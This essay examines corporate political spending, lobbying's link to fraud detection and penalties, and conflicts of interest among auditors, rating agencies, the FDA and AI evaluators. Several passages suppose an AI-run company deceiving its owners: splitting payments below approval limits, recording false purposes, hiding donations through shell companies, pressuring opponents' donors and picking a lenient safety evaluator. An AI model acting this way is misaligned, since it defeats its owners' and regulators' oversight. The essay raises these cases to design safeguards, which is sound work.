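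By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York. Five days before the November election, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area.

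It is hard to judge from election results how much influence the money bought. If a group supports 20 candidates and 18 of them are in safe seats, it could report 18 victories without changing a vote. Those winners may be grateful anyway, and a legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one race may avoid AI bills without receiving a donation or facing an attack. Campaign finance records would show neither effect.

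### What an AI-run organization could add

In US elections, an AI-run company would have little reason to split its donations among many small companies to stay below disclosure thresholds, because a single payment to a 501(c)(4) hides the source for free. Giving a super PAC $2 million in unnamed donations of $200 would take 10,000 companies. If each cost $100 to register, the fees would add $1 million, and the scheme might break the law against donating in another's name.

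Splitting donations would work better where nonprofits have to name their large donors. Under the EU register, for example, a European research group with a budget of €200,000 must name anyone who gives it more than €20,000. An AI could set up ten companies that each give €15,000. Together they would supply three-quarters of the budget, and the group would not have to name any of them.

AI could also make the nonprofits cheaper to run. One company could keep 50 apparently separate patient groups active by having AI write their newsletters, research papers and comments. This is a guess based on what AI can already write, and no one has documented an AI-run company doing it.

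Bank records would be the best way to connect the 50 groups. Banks have to identify their customers and keep records of transfers, so an investigator with a subpoena could follow the money back to a common source. Company registers would often help less, because in 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to the government.

Investigators in the FirstEnergy case learned why payments were made from text messages and from people who talked, because bank records don't show the reason for a payment. An AI manager might leave a fuller record than the executives did, including the plan for the 50 groups, the instructions to each agent and the drafts of every comment. But investigators would need to know which company's logs to demand, and the company would need to have kept them. The AI might also have recorded a false purpose if it had decided to hide its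 real one.

An AI could fool its owners in the same way it could fool the public. If they must approve any payment above $10,000, the AI could pay a trade association $9,000 a month and describe it as membership dues. After a year it would have given $108,000 without their approval. FirstEnergy's agreement with prosecutors closed this gap by requiring a compliance officer to approve every payment to a 501(c)(4), whatever its size, and the board to receive a quarterly report on the amounts, recipients and purposes. An AI-run company could adopt the same rule, as long as the report came from the bank's records rather than the AI.

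### Voluntary and forced disclosure

Some companies already publish their indirect political spending, including payments to trade associations and 501(c)(4)s. The CPA-Zicklin Index, which the nonprofit Center for Political Accountability produces with a research center at the Wharton School, scores large US companies from 0 to 100 on how well they disclose and oversee such spending. The index gives companies a reason to improve, but it relies on what they choose to publish, so a company could score well and leave out its most important payment. FirstEnergy, by contrast, had to publish its payments to 501(c)(4)s during the three-year agreement, when prosecutors could punish it for lying.

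Governments could require every company to do this, or require nonprofits to name their donors. The main objection is that people may stop supporting unpopular causes if their names become public. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had come out had lost their jobs and faced violence. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their largest donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. But the court has generally upheld disclosure rules for election spending, because voters have an interest in knowing who pays for campaigns.

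The objection that disclosure exposes donors to attack is much stronger for individuals than for large companies, which don't risk being attacked at home. A law could require companies to publish what they give to political nonprofits and keep individual donors' names private. But small companies often belong to one person, so naming the company would expose the owner. An exemption for small companies would protect these owners, but an AI could then use many small companies to hide its donations.

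Forced disclosure could also help the organizations it is meant to check. If a nonprofit that campaigns against AI-run care homes has to publish its donors' names, the care-home company's AI could read the list and pressure each donor to stop giving.

Bertrand and colleagues warn that limits on lobbying and political donations could also move influence into channels that are harder to see, as Chicago Booth's *Why We're All Impact Investors Now* reports. A rule that covered only trade associations and 501(c)(4)s, for instance, would give companies a reason to donate to a legislator's favorite charity instead.

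## Whether political influence delays fraud detection and softens enforcement

FirstEnergy spent about $60 million to get a subsidy. A company that is already breaking the law may want something more modest from its political allies, such as a slower investigation or a smaller fine. Several researchers have examined whether companies get such favors. They all studied companies run by people, mostly in the US, and most of their data are more than ten years old.

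### How long lobbying firms went uncaught

Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, studied large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. According to their 2008 working paper, the sample contained 205 frauds, all at firms with at least $750 million in assets. In each case, shareholders filed a class action that the court did not dismiss, and the firm settled for at least $2.5 million. The firm lobbied the federal government in 68 of the cases.

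Fraud at the firms that lobbied went undiscovered for an average of 711 days, compared with 594 days at the other firms. This 117-day difference is only borderline significant, since chance alone would produce one as large about 10% of the time. The evidence for the difference between the medians, 93 days, is stronger. Lobbying firms tend to be large, and fraud at large firms was discovered sooner, so the gap grew to about 300 days when Yu and Yu compared firms of similar size in the same industry.

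They also used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a fraud comes to light on a given day if it hasn't done so already. In its most common form, the chance on day t is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the chance of discovery for a baseline firm, and each x is a trait such as the firm's size or whether it lobbies. For example, a β of −0.7 for lobbying would mean that a lobbying firm faces about half the usual chance of discovery on any given day. Yu and Yu estimated a negative and significant β for lobbying, and it stayed so after they controlled for the motive behind the fraud and the kind of person who discovered it.

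Regulators were the first to find 19% of the frauds at firms that didn't lobby (26 of 137), but only 12% at firms that did (8 of 68). The study's best-known figure, that regulators were 38% less likely to catch lobbying firms, comes from this difference. Five more discoveries by regulators at lobbying firms would have made the rates about equal. The data also include only frauds that somebody found. For other discoverers, such as journalists, analysts and the firm itself, lobbying and non-lobbying firms did not differ significantly. That fits the idea that lobbying influences the government rather than everyone who might notice a fraud.

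The average lobbying firm lost $4.45 billion in market value on the day its fraud came out. Yu and Yu calculate that delaying this loss by 90 days was worth about $41 million at 4% interest, while two years of lobbying cost about $4 million. Directors and top executives also had longer to sell their shares. They sold an average of $440 million during the fraud at lobbying firms, compared with $117 million at fraudulent firms that did not lobby. The buyers of those shares took the loss, so investors as a whole gained nothing from the delay.

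Lobbying may no longer have this effect. In *Securities Class Actions as Disciplinary Mechanisms*, a doctoral thesis, McCarten (2018) also found that managers of firms that lobbied got away with misconduct for longer up to 2004. From 2005 onward, lobbying made no difference to how long they got away with it or to the outcome of the lawsuit. McCarten credits the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened financial reporting after the collapse of Enron. The evidence that lobbying stopped delaying detection is thin, however, because it comes from one thesis chapter. In *Political connections, tacit power and corporate misconduct*, McCarten, Diaz‐Rainey and colleagues (2022) reported longer periods of misconduct at politically connected firms, and their summary of the results gives no year in which this stopped. They counted campaign contributions as well as lobbying, so contributions may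 have continued to delay detection after lobbying no longer did, or the early years may account for most of the effect. They also found that firms that hid misconduct for longer paid larger settlements.

### Lobbying more while the fraud lasts

Among firms that lobbied, those committing fraud at the time spent $3.48 million a year on lobbying, 77% more than the $1.97 million the others spent. Some of this difference is due to size and industry. Compared with similar firms, the fraudulent ones spent about $457,000 more.

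Yu and Yu then compared the fraud years of 57 fraudulent firms that lobbied with the same firms' other years. The firms spent an average of $2.08 million on lobbying in a fraud year, 29% more than the $1.61 million they spent in other years.

For someone trying to spot trouble, this comparison is the most useful result in the study, because comparing a firm with itself rules out explanations that stay the same over time. A drug company might spend $5 million a year on lobbying and a furniture maker $200,000 because drug companies want more from the government. But if the furniture maker raises its spending to $260,000 in the year it starts inflating its sales, its industry can't be the reason. A firm that lobbies out of fear has still given a sign that something is wrong, even if the lobbying gets it nothing.

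A jump in lobbying is a weak sign of fraud, though. A firm that is expanding quickly may both inflate its profits and lobby more. The "other years" also include those after discovery, when a scandal may have left the firm with less money to spend and fewer officials willing to meet it. Fraud is also rare, with only 85 of the 2,053 yearly records of lobbying firms coming from fraud years. If lobbying jumped in 40% of fraud years and 20% of honest ones, an investigator who followed up every jump would look at 34 fraudulent records and 394 honest ones.

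### Lighter penalties

Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that firms with long-term connections through contributions and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when the agency did prosecute. The link was stronger for contributions to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC, and for money spent on lobbying the SEC directly or on lobbyists who used to work there. If connected firms faced less enforcement simply because they were better run, it shouldn't matter so much whom they paid. But a firm that expected trouble with the SEC would probably choose these same people, so the pattern doesn't rule out that guilty firms seek connections.

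*Former members of the U.S. Congress and fraud enforcement* (2018) found that fraud stayed hidden longer at companies with a former member of Congress on the board, and that these companies paid lower penalties when caught. They were also less likely to face an SEC accounting case after shareholders sued them for fraud. The results held when the study controlled for lobbying and campaign contributions. However, companies choose their directors, and those with a lot to hide may have more reason to appoint a former member of Congress.

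Executives can benefit personally, sometimes at their own company's expense. Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023), in *Negation of Sanctions*, studied executives whom the US government had accused of fraud. They added up what each executive and the company's political action committee gave per year while the fraud was going on. An extra $10,000 a year went with:

- a fine that was lower by 1.88% of the executive's annual pay
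- 53 fewer days of being banned from serving as an officer or director
- a 2.67% lower chance of a criminal investigation
- for those whom prosecutors charged, 97 fewer days of probation and 89 fewer days in prison.

The average executive in the sample earned $3.2 million a year, so 53 days of work were worth about $458,000. That is a suspiciously good return on $10,000, like the estimates for the sugar industry's contributions. If contributions really produced that return, every executive with something to hide should have given as much as the law allowed. Contributions may partly reflect other advantages, such as wealth, good lawyers or old friendships. Fulmer and colleagues tested two other explanations, that the government was more lenient with executives who had made money for shareholders and that it rewarded firms with good compliance records. Neither fully explained the difference.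 The results also held when they used a campaign finance reform that changed how much contributions mattered.

Political contributions could help executives in two ways. When contributions were higher, agencies had less money and staff for each case, and SEC cases took longer to resolve. A slow case is more likely to end with a small penalty or none, particularly if the SEC gives it to a new lawyer. Penalties on the company rose as penalties on the executive fell, and the executive was more likely to keep the job. Companies that kept such executives performed worse for up to five years after the case ended, which hurt their shareholders.

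A recent study by Kaishu Wu and Wenjia Yan found a similar pattern in 151 cases of US firms that bribed foreign officials between 1995 and 2020. According to the University of Waterloo's *Politically connected firms face softer penalties for bribery*, connected firms paid smaller penalties relative to what they gained from the bribes, especially when the bribes were large. Wu and Yan found no evidence that these firms committed less serious offenses or cooperated more. They also found that firms often increased their political spending after a heavy penalty, so penalties can affect political spending as well as be affected by it.

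Some claims about political interference have been rejected on review. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Do Individual US Senators Manipulate the Timing of FCPA Enforcement Actions?* examined a working paper on the timing of foreign bribery cases and concluded that individual senators do not manipulate it.

### Fraud that nobody finds

These studies share a basic problem, which is that researchers can't see the frauds that nobody has discovered. A firm's chance of a penalty depends on three things:

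chance of a penalty = V × C × P

V is the chance that a firm breaks the law, C is the chance that the authorities catch a firm that does, and P is the chance that they penalize a firm they catch. Suppose 10% of unconnected firms break the law, the authorities catch half of those, and they penalize 80% of the firms they catch. Then 4% of unconnected firms are penalized. If connected firms break the law twice as often, but the authorities catch only a quarter of the violators and still penalize 80% of those they catch, 4% of connected firms are penalized too. The two groups would have the same penalty rate, even though 16% of connected firms broke the law without penalty, compared with 6% of unconnected firms.

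Hidden fraud can also distort estimates of delay. If half of all frauds at firms that don't lobby came out after one year and half after two, and lobbying doubled these times to two and four years, the true averages would be 1.5 and 3 years. A study that ended after three years would miss the four-year frauds and report averages of 1.5 and 2 years, understating the effect of lobbying by two-thirds. Yu and Yu's data show signs of this problem. Frauds that began in 1997 lasted an average of 830 days, while those that began in 2003 lasted 305, probably in large part because the longer frauds from 2003 had not yet come out.

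The bias can also go in the other direction. If few people watch firms that don't lobby, those firms' longest frauds may never come out, and lobbying firms would then seem to evade detection for longer even if lobbying had no effect. Yu and Yu argue that hidden fraud is less of a problem for large firms, because the public watches them closely and lawyers have a strong incentive to sue them. That is reasonable, but large firms can hide fraud too, as Enron did.

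A sudden increase in scrutiny could help show whether lobbying hides fraud. After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, journalists and short sellers examined its other clients much more closely. If more fraud then came out at the clients that lobbied than at those that didn't, this would suggest lobbying had helped to hide it.

Even a real reduction in investigations might not be a sign of capture. *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2023) models lobbying as a costly way for a firm to tell a regulator how much it would gain from a violation and how much harm the violation would do. A regulator with a limited budget might then sensibly spend less time on a firm whose violations would be nearly harmless, or on one it could hardly deter. The public could benefit from this if the information is true.

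### Close elections and air pollution

Because guilty firms may seek out political connections, researchers need connections that arise partly by chance to measure their effect. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang used congressional elections from 1980 to 2010 that were won by less than five percentage points. Firms that backed the narrow winner gained a connection in office, and firms that backed the narrow loser did not. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be similar. Many firms backed several candidates, so Heitz and colleagues used the share of a firm's candidates in close races who won.

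They then looked at how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act the following year. Firms with more winning candidates faced just as many investigations, but received fewer penalties and paid less. A firm whose share of winners was 32 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) paid about 4.4% less. By the same estimate, a firm whose candidates all won would pay about 13% less than one whose candidates all lost.

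Heitz and colleagues could also check whether the connected firms polluted less, because the EPA measures air quality whether or not it suspects a violation. Readings from monitors within two miles of the firms' plants did not clearly differ between the two groups for any of the seven pollutants tested. V and C therefore seem to have been about the same for both groups, so the difference probably came from P. None of the fraud studies has a comparable independent measure of what firms did.

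Penalties rose again when a firm's politicians lost office, although Heitz and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Special elections held after an unexpected death or resignation gave similar results, but included only 52 candidates. The effect was larger for big donors and for firms whose politicians had more power over the EPA, such as members of the committees that decide its budget. The committee results are less convincing because about 90% of the yearly records counted as connected to the appropriations committee, which left few unconnected ones for comparison.

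Researchers have used committee changes and retirements as natural experiments to show that companies' charitable giving follows committee seats and that lobbyists earn less after the senator they used to work for leaves office. But those studies measured companies' spending, not whether the authorities treated them more leniently.

### Closer reviews at the SEC

In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found that firms that made political contributions or lobbied were more likely to receive SEC comment letters, the opposite of what the enforcement studies would suggest. The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and it sends a comment letter if it has questions. Heese and colleagues collected these letters for 2005 to 2012, covering 5,848 firms, and matched firms that made political contributions with similar firms that didn't. The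 contributors had a 38.5% chance of receiving a letter in a given year, compared with 33.7% for the others. For firms that lobbied, the figures were 35.7% and 32.5%.

The reviews of connected firms were also more thorough. They covered more topics, went through more rounds of questions, took longer and more often involved a supervisor. Firms that lobbied the SEC directly, or were top donors to members of the committees that oversee it, were even more likely to get a letter. These findings give little sign that the firms had captured the agency.

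Heese and colleagues think the most likely way to reconcile this with the enforcement studies is that the SEC's reviewers treat political connections as a warning sign. Reviewers would then find problems early and firms would correct them, so fewer cases would reach the enforcement division. Heese and colleagues also consider three other explanations. Politicians might influence only the enforcement division, but that wouldn't explain why the review division examines connected firms more closely. The two divisions might work together to fix connected firms' problems quietly before they become cases, but that would take more coordination than SEC officials describe. Or fraudulent firms might underreport their political spending, so that earlier studies misjudged which firms were connected.

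This explanation is plausible for accounting, where a firm can correct its figures after a letter. It doesn't explain the air pollution results, because connected firms that had fixed their problems early should have had cleaner air around their plants. Heese and colleagues also found matches for only 768 of the 4,301 yearly records of contributing firms, so the result may not hold for the largest and best-connected ones.

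The SEC and EPA findings do agree that connected firms received at least as much scrutiny as others. A comment letter takes up some of a company's accountants' time, while a prosecution can end an executive's career, so firms have more reason to ask a politician for help with the prosecution. If they do, an agency's inspection figures could look healthy while its penalties were becoming too lenient.

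### How large the effects would be for an AI-run firm

Nobody has studied how political influence affects the investigation of an AI-run firm, so what follows is inference. In the earlier example, a company that cares only about money can earn $10 million from a violation that carries a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine, or an expected fine of $5 million. If political connections reduced the fine by 13%, the expected fine would fall to $4.35 million. Alternatively, suppose lobbying lowered regulators' share of fraud discoveries from 19% to 12%, as in Yu and Yu's sample, and nobody else found the frauds that regulators missed. The chance of a fine would then fall from 10% to 9.3%, and the expected fine to $4.65 million.

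The company would break the law in any of these cases. But if influence cost nothing, either kind would also make a violation that earns $4.8 million worthwhile. In Yu and Yu's sample, which consists mostly of large firms, the median firm that lobbied spent $1.17 million a year, well above either saving ($650,000 or $350,000). That lobbying would not pay for itself on one such violation, but it could for a manager that weighs thousands of them, because the same political connections could help with many cases. The calculation assumes that the published estimates are causal and still hold, which is doubtful. Enforcement has also changed since those estimates were made. For example, the SEC set up a new unit for accounting cases in August 2026, according to Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law.

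A delay of 117 days might be more valuable to an AI manager than to a human one. The insiders in Yu and Yu's sample used the extra time to sell shares, while an AI could use it to move the company's assets or set up sister companies. Prison and director bans would affect only the people around the AI. The closest equivalent to an executive keeping the job would be an AI negotiating a settlement in which the company pays a larger fine and the AI stays in charge, so its owners should not let it negotiate alone.

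An AI-run firm might also find it harder to gain political allies. A firm with few human managers could collect little for a political action committee. Heitz and colleagues found larger reductions in penalties for firms in industries that employed many people in the politician's state, probably because employees vote. A company that had replaced most of its staff with AI would have less to offer a politician worried about reelection.

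An overseer could look for a measure of conduct that the company doesn't control, like the air monitors. For a chain of care homes with an AI manager, this might be the number of residents whom local hospitals treat for falls and infections. If the chain's fines dropped after its favored candidate won, but that number and the frequency of inspections stayed the same, the overseer should ask the agency how it set the fines.

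## Overseers paid by or dependent on those they oversee

FirstEnergy used nonprofits and consulting companies to pass money to the officials who oversaw it. Companies also pay overseers openly and legally. US law requires every publicly traded company to hire and pay an outside auditor, most companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and drug companies pay fees to the agency that approves their drugs. These legal payments can bias an overseer's judgment even when nobody involved is corrupt.

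### How auditors come to agree with their clients

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes three ways in which an auditor depends on a client. The client's managers choose the auditor and are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Auditors often go on to work for companies they have audited. Accounting firms also sell their clients other services, such as consulting, and by 1999 these brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue.

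Moore and colleagues think that few auditors knowingly trade their opinion for a fee. They call the usual process "moral seduction", in which pressures build so gradually that the auditor doesn't notice them. People who want to reach a particular conclusion focus more on the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more critically. Auditors can easily fall into this bias because the client proposes the figures and the auditor only has to accept them. Experiments have found that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

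Small concessions can also grow. Suppose a company records $1 million of sales a few days early, which the rules arguably allow, and the auditor lets it pass. The next year the company does the same with $3 million of sales that are harder to defend. Objecting would now raise questions about the first year, so the auditor finds a reason to agree. By the fourth year the accounts clearly break the rules, and both sides are hiding what they did earlier.

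Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether simply working for a company affects an auditor's judgment. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an investor considering buying into it. Their pay did not depend on their answers, which no real client would see. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

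The result is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037), and the auditors' own estimates of the right figures did not differ significantly between the groups. The auditors were also unusually wary, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias". Their wariness may have made the effect smaller than in a normal audit.

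In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. Each agent also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Agents on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than those who earned more when their side did well. If auditors are similar, removing the financial incentive would not be enough to make them neutral.

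None of these clients was an AI, but the auditors in the first experiment never met their client, so the bias may not depend on the client being human. An AI-run company could also shop for opinions more cheaply than human managers can. If each auditor has a 21% chance of approving a doubtful figure, and the company asks five who judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69%. If hoping to win the company's business raises each auditor's chance of approving to 29%, the chance that at least one approves rises to 82%. A very large company would have fewer auditors to ask, because four firms dominate the market for auditing such companies.

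### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds it rated, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't explain why the difference disappeared, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

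The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a full category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the payments caused the increase.

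However, the higher ratings may also have been more accurate. A company that pays an agency may show it plans and accounts that investors can't see. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. Companies they rated more optimistically also tended to earn higher profits later.

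Private information might matter most for weaker companies, which also have the most to gain from a better rating, so that part of the pattern fits either explanation. Private information less easily explains why ratings rose mainly where fees were high. Both explanations could be partly right, since the agency might have learned more about each company and also given its highest-paying customers the benefit of the doubt.

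Making investors pay might not solve the problem, because investors who already own a bond want it to have a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that clients' positions also bias investor-paid ratings, though less when a company has more sophisticated investors. Another approach, tested with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, is to let neither side choose the auditor.

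### Auditors who also sell advice

The evidence on auditors who sell other services to the companies they audit is much more mixed than that on ratings. Many studies look at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may soon fail. Clients dislike these warnings because they make it harder to borrow, so one might expect an auditor who wants to keep selling advice to give fewer.

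DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between an auditor's fees for non-audit services and its willingness to give a warning. But Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found one in Australia, where auditors who earned more from non-audit services gave fewer warnings to companies in financial trouble.

Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, reviewed 124 publications. Of the 19 they list on going-concern opinions, ten found no effect, four found that higher fees went with worse audits, and five had results that varied with the type of service, client or period. They conclude that, across all their measures, research has not clearly shown that non-audit services make audits worse. But most studies find that investors trust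 an audit less when the auditor earns a lot from non-audit services.

Most of these studies measure what the client pays now, but an auditor may care more about what the client might buy next year. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) examined clients that bought little advice in one year and much more in the next. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling some services to their clients, these companies' accounts showed more signs of manipulated profits in the first year. A study of current fees would have missed this pattern because the companies were still buying little advice that year.

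A missing warning is also ambiguous. The auditor may have given in to the client, or its advice may have fixed the problems that would have required a warning. Consulting can teach an auditor more about the business too, which makes errors easier to find.

DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors resist pressure because they fear lawsuits and losing their reputation. Suppose an accounting firm has 1,000 clients that each pay $1 million a year. The firm keeps $1 million a year by approving one client's false accounts. If there is a 2% chance that the fraud comes out and drives away a tenth of the other clients, the expected loss is about $2 million a year, so the firm should refuse.

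Moore and colleagues point out that a partner in that firm may see it differently, because the partner's career can depend on a single client. The client's anger is also immediate, while lawsuits and scandals are distant and uncertain. When Arthur Andersen's internal watchdogs objected to Enron's accounting, senior people at the firm overruled them.

Auditors have also lobbied to weaken the rules that govern them. The accounting industry supported a 1995 law that reduced what auditors could owe in securities fraud cases. In 2000 the SEC proposed banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The major firms sharply increased their political donations and campaigned against the plan, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to weaken it. The final rule let auditors keep selling most consulting services as long as companies disclosed the fees. Congress passed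 stricter limits only after Enron and WorldCom collapsed.

### Drug companies that fund their regulator

A regulator can also depend on the industry it regulates for money. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to review their drugs by set deadlines. By 2008 the fees covered more than half of the budget for reviewing drugs, according to Claims Journal (2008).

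*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* found that drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They were already falling and would probably have reached 20.4 months without the fees, so the fees account for about six of the ten months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the median time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, also says that about 70% of new medicines now reach the US first, whereas in 1992, 70% reached other countries first.

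Whether the drugs became less safe is disputed. Clinical Research News' *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (2014) describes a study of 748 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 2009. Of the drugs approved after the law passed, 26.7% were later withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 21.2% of those approved before, Pharma Manufacturing reports. Half of these warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. The newer drugs had less time to receive warnings, so the true difference may be larger. But the FDA may simply have become quicker to issue warnings.

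The evidence from withdrawals alone is less consistent. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that the rate of safety withdrawals had recently risen. A later Tufts University study, covered in Applied Clinical Trials, found no link between faster approval and withdrawals, and said the rate had fallen since 2000. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the rate a lot.

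Another study, which Claims Journal covered, looked at drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals were 5.5 times as common among these drugs, and black box warnings 4.4 times as common. FDA staff disputed the data, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if rushed decisions were worse, the cause would be the deadlines, which Congress could have set even if taxes had paid for the reviews.

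It is also unclear why the fees made reviews faster. One explanation is that they paid for more reviewers, but the Cato Institute notes little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget affected the speed of reviews before 1992. It describes a competing view that the fees created new political pressure to approve drugs quickly. The money also changed the agency's priorities. GAO found that a smaller share of the FDA's funds was available for other work, and that the fee program had contributed to heavier workloads, less training and more departures among reviewers.

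Unlike an auditor's clients, drug companies can't withhold their fees from the FDA. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US can't choose another regulator, and it owes the application fee even if the FDA rejects the drug. Rejecting a drug therefore doesn't lose the FDA a customer. The law also forbids using the fees to replace funding from Congress.

Drug companies can still bargain as a group because the law expires every five years. The current version ends on September 30, 2027, and the FDA has already negotiated terms for 2028 to 2032. RAPS's *GDUFA IV*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA spent months negotiating with industry over a similar program for generic drugs. The proposed terms for new drugs include an extra meeting with the company before it applies and another after the FDA inspects its factory. These meetings could solve problems early,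 but they would also give companies more time with the people who judge them.

A compulsory fee protects a regulator best when many companies pay it. Suppose a state charges AI-run care homes for their inspections, and the fees cover 60% of the inspectors' budget. If 300 companies share the cost equally, each provides 0.2% of the budget, and the inspectors would hardly notice if one left the state. If there are only three companies, each provides 20%, and inspectors could lose their jobs if one left. But if copies of one AI ran all 300 companies, they could threaten to leave together, and the inspectors' jobs could again be at risk.

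### Who tests AI models

Developers' own employees do much of the testing of the most advanced AI models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists outside testers including contractors paid by the developers, independent researchers and government bodies. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but public funding doesn't make them independent of politics. In 2025, the US government shifted CAISI's focus from safety toward standards and innovation. CAISI also has no power to make developers report incidents.

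METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it did accept free model access and computing credits. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 that August, it disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval.

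An evaluator that takes no payment can still depend on a developer for access. A developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with the next model, or none, much as a company can replace its auditor. Reputation also protects an evaluator less than it protects an accounting firm, because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator that works with four developers would lose a quarter of its work if one dropped it, while an accounting firm with 1,000 clients could lose one with little harm.

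Mehta points out that outside evaluators often have less access than a developer's own staff, and proposes a score that takes this into account:

testing score = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Independence can be as high as 1. Access is 1 for testers who can examine the whole model and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions and read the answers, although Mehta stresses that the access values are placeholders. If a developer's staff spend 1,000 hours with full access and the regulator sets their independence at 0.3, they contribute 300 points. An outside group with an independence of 1 contributes 1,000 points for the same hours if it has full access, but only 200 if it can only send questions.

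The score would give developers a reason to open their models to outsiders, but it would also let them raise their score by adding hours of biased testing. A developer could earn 1,000 points by having staff with an independence of 0.1 test a model for 10,000 hours. If those staff all tend to excuse the same kind of failure, the extra hours won't reveal it. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a minimum score from independent testers alone.

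Another proposal would let developers choose their overseer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several certifiers could compete on cost and methods, which might produce better tests than a single slow regulator. But a developer choosing among certifiers would be in a similar position to a bond issuer choosing a rating agency. The bond evidence suggests that Ball's plan would need the safeguards it includes against a race to the bottom.

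The choice of evaluator matters even more when an AI runs the company. If the AI can hire the firm that tests whether the AI is safe to leave in charge, it can pick a lenient firm or decide how much the firm sees. The owners should therefore choose and pay the evaluator themselves, and give it access without going through the AI.

### Regulators that rely on the industry's AI

A regulator can depend on an industry's tools as well as its money. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) says that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The government has been cutting its expert staff at the same time. An agency that replaces its analysts with an AI system may find it hard to go back, because the people who knew how to do the work have left.

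In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their models to federal agencies for $1. Moore and colleagues describe a similar practice among auditors, called low-balling, in which a firm offers a cheap audit to start a relationship that may become profitable later. An agency that has built its work around a developer's model has a reason to avoid a dispute that could end its access, even if the discount was only meant as marketing.

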